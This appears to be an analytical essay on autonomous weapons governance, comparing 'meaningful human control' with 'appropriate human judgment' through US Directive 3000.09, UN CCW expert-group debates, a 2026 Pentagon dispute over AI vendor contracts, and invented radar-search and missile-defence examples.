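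The directive requires testing for every weapon it covers, whichever route the weapon takes through procurement. The tests include realistic trials, checks of hardware and software, repeated cybersecurity tests and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". After the first operational tests, the department's test director can order further data collection, and later changes to the system must be tested to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. These later checks matter for software that developers revise every few weeks, because the weapon in the field a year later may differ from the one that passed its trials.

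The directive requires both operators and commanders to understand what the system can and cannot do autonomously under realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. It treats this understanding mainly as a matter of training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a similar understanding, but also a sense of being answerable.

### How a waiver works

Under Paragraph 4.2, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c" in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to publish it.

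The waiver clause names only the paragraphs on senior review. Read literally, it leaves in place the sentence on human judgment, the testing duties and the separate duty to carry out a legal review. On that reading, the Deputy Secretary cannot waive the judgment requirement, but can waive the review in which officials outside the weapon's programme check whether it has been met. In an emergency, that may be the only check that would have stopped the weapon.

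Congress included a section titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" in the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A duty to notify makes it harder to grant a waiver unnoticed, but does not prevent one.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The United States set out its reasons in a working paper on human-machine interaction, which it submitted to the GGE in August 2018. It started from the idea that a machine should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and argued that "control" is a poor term for what achieves this.

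One reason is that people can have control without judgment. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but press a button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike, exercising little or no judgment over the use of force. Article 36 considers nearly the same operator not to be in control. The United States takes "control" to mean operating the machine, while Article 36 takes it to include understanding what the machine is about to do.

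The paper also argues that taking control away from a person can serve that person's intentions better. Its example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force uses in fighter aircraft. When the system detects that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over the controls, pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. The pilot has less control for a few seconds but gets the outcome they wanted. The paper applies the same reasoning to weapons that guide themselves, which can be faster and more accurate than a person steering by hand. If a missile homes in on the tank that a gunner chose, the gunner's decision has more effect on the outcome than it would with an unguided shell.

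This argument is convincing when the intention is settled before the machine takes over. Hardly any pilot wants to fly into a hillside, and terrain is not disguised as something else. The gunner has already picked the tank. A commander who sends a loitering munition to look for radars has a less complete intention, because it has exceptions the commander has not listed, such as when a bus is beside the radar. The examples therefore show that manual control is often unnecessary for guiding a weapon to a target, but they give much less support to letting the weapon choose the target.

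The paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between domains such as sea and land, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of a single weapon. For instance, a computer may be better at working out when to fire an interceptor, while a person should decide whether to switch the defensive system on. Unlike Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, the United States' version has no default level, and each state decides what is appropriate.

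### Criticisms and replies

Critics have focused on the directive's lack of a minimum level of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the requirement reflects the value of human judgment but called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up its ambiguity. The Arms Control Association noted that the new text, like the old, does not explain "appropriate levels of human judgment". A reviewer could reject a weapon for leaving too little room for judgment, but the directive does not specify how much is enough, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same loitering munition while both applying the rule correctly.

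The directive is also internal policy. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it binds only the Department of Defense. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces. It creates no obligation to other countries, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally. A treaty rule with the same vague wording would at least be harder to withdraw.

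Defenders can answer that the directive, unlike most statements of principle, obliges officials to act. Pentagon staff must produce test results, training plans and a legal opinion, and named officials must approve them. A government can endorse meaningful human control in Geneva without any comparable procedure at home. Kahn describes the directive as one of the first initiatives of its kind, and CSIS called the review process "incredibly rigorous". Amoroso and Tamburrini's comparison of MANTIS with the Harpy also offers a practical defence of the directive's lack of a fixed minimum.

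The strength of this reply depends on whether the department follows its procedures, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed at best. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of AI projects at the Pentagon. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "Responsible AI" tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets was authorized to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

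The survey does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than the directive. Not all ten projects were autonomous weapons, or weapons at all, and some were at an early stage. But the directive relies on the same AI principles and the same kind of expert staff, so a shortage of those experts would weaken its review process.

### The contract dispute of 2026

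In February 2026, a dispute over an AI company's contract tested the practical difference between "control" and "judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January the Pentagon had ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

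Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The company's limit was stricter than the department's own policy. Directive 3000.09 lets the department field a fully autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews, so Anthropic wanted to exclude a use that can be lawful.

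OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published part of the wording. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the AI system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently in any case where law, regulation or department policy requires "human control".

The value of this limit depends on where such a requirement exists. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow for appropriate human judgment. It uses "operator control" in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, where the operator must keep control over the selection of targets. If a weapon does not meet that condition, the directive treats it as autonomous and, unless an exemption applies, requires senior review, but does not forbid it. Read literally, the clause therefore excludes almost nothing under the directive alone, and any real limit would have to come from another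 law or policy.

On a more generous reading, "human control" is a loose name for whatever human role the department's policy requires. The clause would then keep OpenAI's models out of any weapon that left too little room for human judgment. The department's policy already rules out such weapons, so OpenAI would gain a contractual right to hold the department to its existing standard, but not to a higher one. The department would also still decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

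OpenAI pointed to two further protections. The contract cites the directive dated January 2023, and the company said those standards would continue to apply to its systems even if the policy changed. It also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, which makes it difficult to build them into a weapon that has to work without a connection. The cloud restriction probably limits more than the clause does, at least for weapons that carry their own computers. It has less effect on a model that helps to choose targets from a data centre and passes them to a weapon elsewhere.

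That arrangement also fits poorly with the directive, which classifies weapons one system at a time. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that the definitions need to change to reflect this. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

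### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The update is meant to ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

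The memorandum does not mention human judgment, but it requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". American diplomats had resisted the word "control" in Geneva for years, yet a version of it is now in the policy that the new directive must be consistent with. This version is weak, because a supervisor who notices a bad strike and corrects the system before the next one would seem to satisfy it, whereas Article 36 wants an informed person to decide on each attack beforehand.

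The same memorandum addresses disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts, subject to limited waivers, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Vendors will therefore find it harder to obtain limits stricter than the directive's, which makes the directive's wording more important.

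A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. He asked how the department would limit the dangers if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Campaigners criticize the directive's wording on human judgment as too weak, but Gallego defended it, presumably because its replacement could be weaker.

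The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. In early December it was still publicly unclear whether the department had issued the update, and the January 2023 text was the latest version whose contents were publicly known. Meanwhile the department was preparing to use many more of the weapons that the directive governs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of a Pentagon project set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its initial operating capability. Hegseth, who oversees the officials who decide what level of judgment is appropriate, had said in a January speech quoted by NPR that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

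## Control and judgment applied to the same attack

American diplomats have resisted the word "control" for years and campaigners have insisted on it, but it is unclear how often the choice of word would change what a commander must do. The adjectives make this harder to tell, because neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" specifies how much is required. Suppose everyone agreed on how much human involvement an attack needs and disagreed only over whether to call it control or judgment.

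"Control" and "judgment" could still differ in what people direct (the weapon, the attack or only its effects), when they have to act, and whether their duty is to take care or to be able to act. Delegates in Geneva argued about all three points on 1 September 2026 while discussing the Chair's draft paragraphs on the human role. The United Nations transcripts of that debate are unofficial and were produced by speech-recognition software, so they are more reliable for each government's argument than for its exact words.

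### A search for radars

Suppose a commander launches a group of loitering munitions, similar to the Harpy, over 400 square kilometres of coast to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defence radars. The figures here are invented. The area holds three civilian emitters per 100 square kilometres, such as weather radars and the navigation radars of boats, or 12 in total. The munitions have a 2 percent chance of mistaking each emitter for a target. The expected number of wrong engagements is 12 × 0.02 = 0.24, or about one for every four missions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent.

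If the commander uses the same munitions and software but restricts the search to 50 square kilometres, it will cover 1.5 civilian emitters on average, and the expected number of wrong engagements falls to 0.03, or about one every 33 missions. This calculation assumes that the emitters are evenly spread. If the smaller area included a harbour with eight civilian radars, the expected number would be 0.16, so restricting the search helps much less when the commander does not know where the emitters are.

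These figures cannot establish whether the attack is lawful. A mistaken strike on an unattended weather radar might hurt nobody, while one on a ferry could kill dozens of people. Proportionality also depends on what the commander expects to gain by destroying the air defences.

### Before launch: control over the weapon or over its effects

A rule about judgment requires the commander to weigh these risks before deciding to launch, while a rule about control requires the commander to have some power over them. Before launch, it is hard to satisfy either rule without satisfying most of the other. A commander who finds a risk of 0.03 acceptable and 0.24 excessive needs munitions that will stay inside the smaller area. If nobody can set a boundary, the commander can only cancel the attack or accept the higher risk. A commander who can set a boundary but knows nothing about the civilian emitters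 has no good reason to choose one boundary over another.

Several delegations described the relationship roughly this way. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom argued that people judge an attack's expected effects and then act on those judgments through "measures of control". Canada said that human judgment determines how much control a situation requires and what form it should take. Switzerland added that, besides making an assessment, someone must put the necessary technical and operational measures in place. If a commander worked out that 50 square kilometres was the safe limit but launched with the boundary still set at 400, that judgment would not have limited the attack.

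The main disagreement at this stage is over what "control" refers to. Sri Lanka came closest to demanding control over the weapon itself. It wanted continuous oversight and considered "indirect" control a loophole that would reduce the human role to programming before the mission. The ICRC, by contrast, held that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. On this view, restricting the search to 50 square kilometres is an act of human control, even if nobody communicates with the munitions after launch.

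The ICRC's reading also weakens the American objection to the word "control". If control means control over effects, a pilot has more of it when the aircraft automatically avoids a hillside. The United States told the meeting that weapons had contained automated measures of control for decades, and that these carried out human judgments about what the law required. A software boundary around the search area would presumably be one of these measures. The commander would set the same boundary whether it was described as human control over effects, as the ICRC would describe it, or as an automated control that carries out a human judgment, as the United States would.

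Both approaches also depend on the 2 percent error rate being right, because a commander who can't rely on that figure is poorly placed to exercise judgment or control. If the enemy's neighbours began using a new model of civilian radar that the munitions misread 10 percent of the time, the wider search would lead to 1.2 wrong engagements on average. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan argued on 2 September that people can judge a system's anticipated effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and that the judgment means something only if the system then behaves consistently.

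The ICRC wants to restore the limit to objects that are military by nature because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus that carries soldiers, for example, may return to civilian use before the strike. In this attack, the limit would keep the munitions from targeting a civilian air-traffic radar that the enemy had borrowed for air defence. But it would leave the 0.24 unchanged, because the commander never meant to attack the 12 civilian emitters.

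### After launch: how long a judgment lasts

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that, during the 2025 talks, the Chair asked delegates which contextual factors should determine "the necessary amount and timing" of human judgement and control. He suggested an answer in August 2026. Under his wording, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined, on the basis of the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

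Governments on both sides objected to this condition. Israel feared that it would require a person to make a determination for each use, when people might exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United States accepted that people must make certain judgments in good faith, but did not think that existing law required a specific finding of legal compliance or that such a finding was always practical.

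Others thought the condition demanded too little. New Zealand worried that a state could satisfy it just by finding that the attack would be lawful. Norway read it to mean that a determination before activation would always be enough, but thought this was only sometimes true. Pakistan pointed out that the determination might replace control. A state could conclude in good faith that a system would comply with the law, and so satisfy the paragraph even if it could not constrain what the system did next.

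Ireland argued that the longer a weapon operates autonomously, the wider the gap between the human judgment and the use of force, and the less meaningful a single determination made before activation becomes. In the radar example, an estimate of 12 civilian emitters might be accurate for twenty minutes but badly out of date after six hours.

A long flight could also give the munitions more chances to make a mistake. The 2 percent error rate assumes one look at each emitter. If the munitions checked every emitter six times, and each check carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of an error would rise to about 11 percent per emitter and the expected number of wrong engagements would rise to about 1.4. These figures are probably too high, since software that classifies an emitter correctly once will usually do so again, but they show why limits on duration matter even if nothing on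 the ground changes.

The American directive limits the time and area in which a weapon can operate after launch, but it does not require anyone to reconsider the attack at a set time. Most versions of meaningful human control also call for someone to be able to intervene.

Norway suggested renewing the human decision by limiting how many engagements a system can carry out before it needs some form of reauthorization. If the limit were two, the munitions in the example could make at most two wrong strikes before a person had to decide whether to continue. The Chair had removed a reference to the number of engagements from his draft, and Italy supported the deletion. Italy doubted that such a limit would be an effective control and thought it could lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because a commander could get around a low limit by launching more of them.

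### When circumstances change: care and capacity

Suppose that an hour after launch, a storm drives civilian boats towards the coast and the density of civilian emitters triples. The expected number of wrong engagements rises from 0.24 to 0.72 for a search of 400 square kilometres, and from 0.03 to 0.09 for a search of 50 square kilometres. The smaller search is still safer after the storm than the larger one was before it, so tight limits before launch can partly substitute for later intervention. But the commander of the larger search now knows that the attack is three times as dangerous to civilians as it was at launch.

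In reply to American proposals, Pakistan argued that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. What the rule requires next depends on which of the two it demands. A commander who studied the area, checked the weather forecast and launched in good faith has fulfilled a duty to take care, even if the munitions have no radio link and nobody can recall them. The same commander has fallen short of a duty to have the capacity to act, because nobody can apply a new judgment about the storm to munitions already launched.

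The two duties are partly linked. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, but does not specify whether they must choose a weapon they can call off. Norway argued that the article's duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, and that they must remain able to act on the result. On that reading, the duty of care implies a duty to retain this ability, at least when a commander can foresee that the situation may change during the weapon's flight.

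The United States moved some way towards this position on the afternoon of 1 September. It acknowledged the Irish concern about long intervals and proposed that the text list measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". In the radar example, recalling munitions without a radio link is not feasible. Under this qualification, a state whose weapons are hardest to recall could therefore have to do the least.

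The United States could answer that it also treats some measures as always necessary, including assessing the anticipated effects and taking steps to limit civilian harm. A careful commander would count the missing link as a risk before launch, and might choose a smaller area, a shorter flight or another weapon. This is a fair reply, but protecting civilians would still depend on how well the commander predicts the storm. A requirement for capacity would help even if the prediction was wrong.

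Capacity is not enough by itself either. A commander who has a working radio link, hears about the storm and does nothing has not taken care, despite being able to act. The United States raised a similar problem with draft wording under which those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects. It argued that people must limit the effects where the rules on attack require it. The ICRC described the draft wording as a minimum that required only the ability to limit effects. On this point, the American proposal was arguably the more demanding.

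It also matters who has the capacity. The draft allowed a weapon's mission parameters to change substantially if a human made or authorized the change. Belgium observed that this could be any human, including someone at the manufacturer who approved a change that the weapon had proposed. If the munitions sent a request to extend their search along the coast, a distant technician could approve it without knowing about the boats. Belgium wanted the text to specify a person operating the system.

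Keeping the capacity to intervene has military disadvantages. An enemy can jam a radio link, and Türkiye argued that systems need enough autonomy to defend themselves and complete their missions when communications fail. India noted that a weapon's design may not always allow it to be deactivated in time. China mentioned small systems that deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Munitions could, for instance, abandon the search after thirty minutes unless they received a new order. The commander could then stop the attack after the storm by sending no new order, although this could take up to half an hour. The enemy could also end the attack by jamming the order, so armed forces might not want this feature.

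### Missiles that arrive in seconds

The strongest objection to requiring this kind of capacity concerned air defence. Ireland had proposed that people must retain the judgment needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and the capacity to give effect to that judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. When threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully while the defence is operating.

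In another invented example, a warship detects six missiles 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, so they will arrive in 50 seconds. If an operator needs 10 seconds to check and approve each interception, the sixth approval comes 10 seconds after the missiles hit, even before allowing for the interceptor's flight. A limit of two engagements would be worse, since the system would stop with four missiles on the way. Czechia opposed numerical limits for a similar reason, arguing that a system facing many incoming threats may need a large number of engagements in a very short time.

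Norway replied to Singapore that it did not read the Irish wording as a demand for constant direct control. It explained that if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, that person must be able to apply the outcome to the system at that time. The warship's captain makes the main judgments before the attack, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode and which directions, speeds and altitudes it should cover. During the 50 seconds, the missiles remain military objects and there may be nothing new to weigh.

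By contrast, the captain would have time to respond to an airliner approaching the defended area. At 250 metres per second, an airliner 100 kilometres away would take 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to reach the ship. In that time the captain can judge that the automatic mode has become too dangerous in that direction, and needs a way to restrict it or switch it off. Norway's interpretation requires that the captain be able to do this, but does not require the captain to approve each interception. It therefore answers most of Singapore's objection while preserving the captain's ability to intervene.

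Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, and Norway's reply does not fully resolve this difficulty. If the airliner appears only after an interceptor has passed that point, a new judgment is useless, even if the law calls for one. Finland noted that an autonomous weapon's onboard system may still be able to abort when its operator cannot, as a Harpy does if the radar goes silent. But the onboard system can respond only to changes it can detect, and the munitions in the radar example cannot detect a storm or tell why there are suddenly more boats.

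Finland and Germany both wanted to drop "throughout the operation of the system" from the Irish sentence but could otherwise work with it. This would make little difference for the warship, since the captain would still be able to switch the defence off. It could matter much more for the radar search, because a state might argue that its commander had the capacity to give effect to a judgment at launch, by choosing the area and the flight time, and that the text required no such capacity afterwards. Ireland wanted to prevent a single determination before activation from standing in for human judgment indefinitely, and the shorter sentence would do this less reliably.

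### Where the two phrases give different answers

For many attacks, it would not matter whether the rule required control or judgment. The table applies both standards to the warship and to versions of the radar search. Control here includes understanding the attack and being able to act on new information, as most campaigners want.

| Attack | If the rule requires control | If the rule requires judgment |
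|---|---|---|
| Warship's missile defence, with a captain who can switch it off | Met | Met |
| Radar search over 50 square kilometres for 20 minutes, no radio link | Arguably met, because tight limits leave little time for change | Met if the commander weighed the likely effects |
| Radar search over 400 square kilometres for six hours, no radio link | Not met | Can be met by a careful decision before launch |
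| Radar search with a radio link and an operator who approves every strike by reflex | Not met | Not met |

An operator who acts by reflex exercises neither meaningful human control nor appropriate human judgment. The United States and Article 36 disagree only over whether to say that such an operator has control.

The two standards differ mainly over the long search without a radio link. A commander might make a thoughtful, well-informed decision to launch it and still be unable to do anything about the storm. A rule about judgment can allow this if the decision was careful enough, but a rule about control can allow it only if people may exercise all of their control before launch, as they could for some weapons under Horowitz and Scharre's version.

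Whether a rule says "control" or "judgment" is therefore an unreliable guide to how strict it is. Ireland's proposal framed its main duty in terms of judgment, but it also required people to remain able to act on that judgment while the weapon was operating. It would restrict the long search more than a rule that required "control" but let the commander exercise all of it indirectly, by setting a boundary of 400 square kilometres and launching the weapon.

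## "Meaningful", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate": who sets the threshold

The terms "control" and "judgment" do not specify how much of either a commander must exercise, so drafters have tried to set the threshold with an adjective. "Meaningful" implies a minimum, wherever the attack takes place, below which a person's part in it is too small to count as control. "Appropriate" implies a level that can rise or fall with the circumstances, so somebody has to decide what is appropriate, usually the state that wants to use the weapon.

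Campaigners chose "meaningful" partly for this reason. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 conceded that any word placed before "human control" would be ambiguous. Crootof (2016) quotes the passage in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* and reports that Article 36 preferred a general word to one that depends on context, such as "appropriate". It also decided against "effective" and "sufficient" because they depend on outcomes. If a weapon happens to hit only lawful targets, a government could call its control of the weapon effective even though nobody had thought about the attack.

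The human involvement required can vary with context even if there is a minimum. Article 36 told the experts in March 2025 that it had always understood "meaningful" to depend on context, according to the United Nations transcript. A captain whose ship is under missile attack might therefore need to be less involved than a commander searching a populated coast, as long as neither falls below the minimum. The two adjectives differ in whether they set a minimum that applies in every context.

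### The charge that "meaningful" is subjective

Australia told the same session that "meaningful human control" was vague, open to differing interpretations and of little help to states trying to comply with IHL. Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, had illustrated the problem with three imaginary states. The first requires an informed person to approve each action the weapon takes. The second requires only that an operator can watch and veto. The third counts the original programming as sufficient control. All three could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control, and the third would give up almost nothing. Crootof cites an account of a 2014 meeting at which an American delegate implied a view similar to the third state's, that people would of course control autonomous weapons because people program them.

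Longer definitions help, but they still contain imprecise terms. Crootof expects that once states adopt Horowitz and Scharre's components, for instance, they will argue about what counts as an "informed" decision, "sufficient" information or "proper" training, though she considers that a more productive argument.

Supporters of the word answered its critics in March 2025. Norway said its core meaning had become quite clear over the years, though it was still "a bit fuzzy around the edges". Austria and the Philippines defended it as protection against nominal human input, where a person takes part in an attack without really influencing it. Austria added that if the word had no meaning yet, delegates were there to give it one.

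These replies are only partly convincing. Under all the lists of components, a person who fires whenever a light comes on lacks meaningful control. Crootof's third state could agree and still claim that its programmers have meaningful control, because the word "meaningful" implies a minimum but doesn't specify it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest locating the threshold by asking why people object to weapons that select and engage targets alone. They give three reasons: such weapons could not comply with IHL, would probably leave a gap in accountability, and would violate human dignity. Control that addresses none of these problems is perfunctory. An operator who approves every strike by reflex clearly falls below the threshold, having done nothing to protect civilians and being hard to blame fairly.

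The test is harder to apply in less obvious cases. Crootof doubts that even well-informed control would close the accountability gap. A trained operator could launch a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody intended, and international criminal law generally punishes only wilful violations. States that reject the argument from dignity would also set a lower minimum than states that accept it.

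### How low an "appropriate" level can go

The corresponding charge against "appropriate" is that the appropriate level of human judgment might be close to none. Suppose officials are assessing a defence against drone swarms. The swarms arrive too fast for anyone to review targets, the enemy jams radio links and there are too few operators. Each of these facts is part of the context and a reason to require less human judgment. The officials could conclude that one decision to switch the system on at the start of a campaign, weeks before most of the attacks, is an appropriate level of judgment.

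American statements give this worry some support. In March 2025 the United States pointed out that almost every delegation already possesses weapons in which autonomous technologies control how targets are identified, selected and engaged, and it inferred that human control is not always necessary. The United States could reply that it was speaking of control, and that its directive still requires room for judgment. A rule that people must be able "to exercise" judgment does presuppose that there is some judgment to exercise. Commanders must also follow the law of attack, but if that law provides the whole minimum, the word "appropriate" adds nothing to it.

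A treaty's drafters could set a minimum for "appropriate" by defining it. The July 2024 draft of the rolling text did roughly this by treating weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation" as operating without context-appropriate human involvement and judgement. Article 36 (2024) supported this wording, which would prevent states from describing a reflexive button press as appropriate to any context. Stop Killer Robots also accepted in March 2025 that "appropriate" might be meant to express the same substance as "meaningful", but warned that it may have more specific meanings in national policies.

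The position of the adjective can also matter. The Philippines found "context-appropriate human control and judgment" limiting and subjective, and proposed "human control and judgment in appropriate contexts". It wanted stronger wording, but a government could read the new phrase to mean that some contexts require no human control.

What states find appropriate can also change gradually. Bode (2025) describes social norms as often implicit understandings of appropriateness that governments typically do not discuss in public. If operators get used to approving targets within a few seconds, that may come to seem appropriate even though no government decided it was.

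### What gave older standards their content

IHL already relies on open-ended terms. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty defines either term numerically. Open-endedness alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a term. It is more useful to ask how lawyers learned what these words require.

The CCW partly settles what "feasible" means. Its 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as "practicable or practically possible", given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The 1996 version of its protocol on mines repeats the definition and lists some of the circumstances: the effects on local civilians, possible protective measures such as fences and warnings, the available alternatives and the military need for the minefield. In March 2025 the United States,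 while resisting new labels for the human role, told the experts that feasible precautions had a well-accepted interpretation and practice.

Courts and prosecutors have done more to define "excessive". In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to put the same value on military advantage and civilian injury, and proposed using the values of a "reasonable military commander". Three years later, in the *Galić* case on the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Neither formula settles hard cases, but both make the test what a reasonable person could have thought, rather than what the commander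 did think.

The user of force makes the first assessment under these standards too, but other people can check it. They can judge whether harm is excessive by comparing it with the expected military advantage. A requirement of "appropriate" human judgment alone specifies no such comparison. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS partly supplied one by stating that context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. A state that could not ensure compliance would have too little judgement and control, even if it had a reasonable excuse.

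Human Rights Watch (2016) observes that other legal frameworks treat control as a threshold for liability or as a source of duties to prevent harm. When international courts try commanders for crimes by their troops, they ask whether the commander had "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Courts developed that definition through trials. Few disputed airstrikes reach a court, and armed forces often keep their reasoning secret, so the meaning of "meaningful" or "appropriate" in a rule on autonomous weapons would probably come mostly from military manuals and weapon reviews, which the states themselves write.

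### Crootof's case for vagueness and its limit

Crootof thinks the vagueness of "meaningful human control" may be its strength. International law rests on consent, and states often agree on a broad principle before working out the details. The right to life, for example, has wide support among governments that disagree about abortion and capital punishment. Roff and Moyes explain that advocates deliberately left the particulars of "meaningful human control" open "so as to foster conversation and agreement".

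Crootof adds that flexible terms suit new technology because they can forbid the extremes and leave room to adapt. International law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering, and both rules leave intermediate cases on which people can disagree in good faith. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were inherently indiscriminate, the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such. Crootof expects that if states add meaningful human control to their weapon reviews, their practice will gradually give the term a concrete meaning.

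Her landmine example can also support the opposite conclusion, because the general rule did not end that dispute. Many states eventually banned anti-personnel mines by name in a 1997 treaty, which the United States never joined. A vague standard may bring states into negotiations, but the states that joined the treaty needed a specific prohibition to settle which mines they could keep.

Crootof worries about an overly strict reading of "meaningful human control". She imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human pilot. A definition that valued human control above everything else would favour the bomber. In many cases, though, the guided weapon would be better for both sides, because it keeps the crew out of danger and its accuracy reduces the need for excessive force. She therefore proposes an "interpretative floor" made up of distinction, proportionality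 and feasible precautions, and argues that states should reject any definition that puts control first when doing so increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

Despite its name, this floor limits only how strictly states may read the phrase, not how loosely, so the state that counts programming as control could accept it without changing anything. It also gives little guidance when soldiers' and civilians' interests conflict, for instance when waiting for a second look at a target would spare a family in the area but expose a patrol to fire.

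### The Chair's background paper

In May 2025 the Chair of the expert group circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" before an online consultation. Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, sets out the three questions he asked delegates to answer:

- Does compliance with IHL always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets?
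- Does the term "context-appropriate" acknowledge that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects and engages a target?
- Which contextual factors should decide how much judgement and control is necessary, and when?

He had first tried guiding questions on human control at the March session, and they led to a debate that Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, considered one of the group's most in-depth in recent years. The second question shows that a government that accepts "context-appropriate" as a compromise may also be conceding that, for some weapons, all of the human control can come before launch.

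Human Rights Watch (2025) read the paper as implying that kill switches are a direct form of control and parameters set in advance an indirect one, and complained that it was unclear whether there were other forms. The paper acknowledged that the usefulness of such parameters depends on their quality. Human Rights Watch replied that how far ahead people set them also matters, because the weapon's user has to judge proportionality at the time of a specific attack.

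Australia, Brazil, France and Germany answered that direct control is not always necessary, and Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. Austria objected to treating "indirect" as a synonym for "earlier", because it regarded indirect control as a different quality of control that people can also exercise during the engagement. For example, an operator who shrinks the search area while a munition is in flight controls it indirectly.

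Varella reports that Ireland named several contextual factors, including the surroundings, the nature of the target, and the technology's capabilities and predictability. Weapons on the open sea might need less direct control than weapons in a city, and people would have to exercise more judgment where combatants are hard to tell from civilians. France added the system's transparency, the way it learns and the data it uses. A statement by iPRAW, an international research panel on autonomous weapons, shows why such factors matter even for a single function. A system that fires at incoming munitions could be under meaningful human control through its design and continued supervision. Before the same system counterattacks the source of the fire, someone has to understand the situation there and make a legal judgment.

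In these examples, the required level of human control rises with the danger to civilians. Speed and jamming are also contextual factors, but they favor a lower level. If a text lists factors without stating which may lower the level, whoever weighs them decides the result.

Human Rights Watch would reverse the order of reasoning, so that the level of human judgment and control determines whether a context is appropriate. If an operator cannot keep up with a weapon in a crowded city, this approach rules out using it there. A supporter of "context-appropriate" control could reach the same conclusion by finding that a city requires more control than the weapon allows, but only if difficulty in controlling the weapon never counts as a reason to require less. Human Rights Watch also doubts that states would respect limits on context. Supporters of cluster munitions argued that the weapons would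 be safe against tanks in a desert, but states that had them then repeatedly used them in cities and towns.

### British, French, Chinese and Russian thresholds

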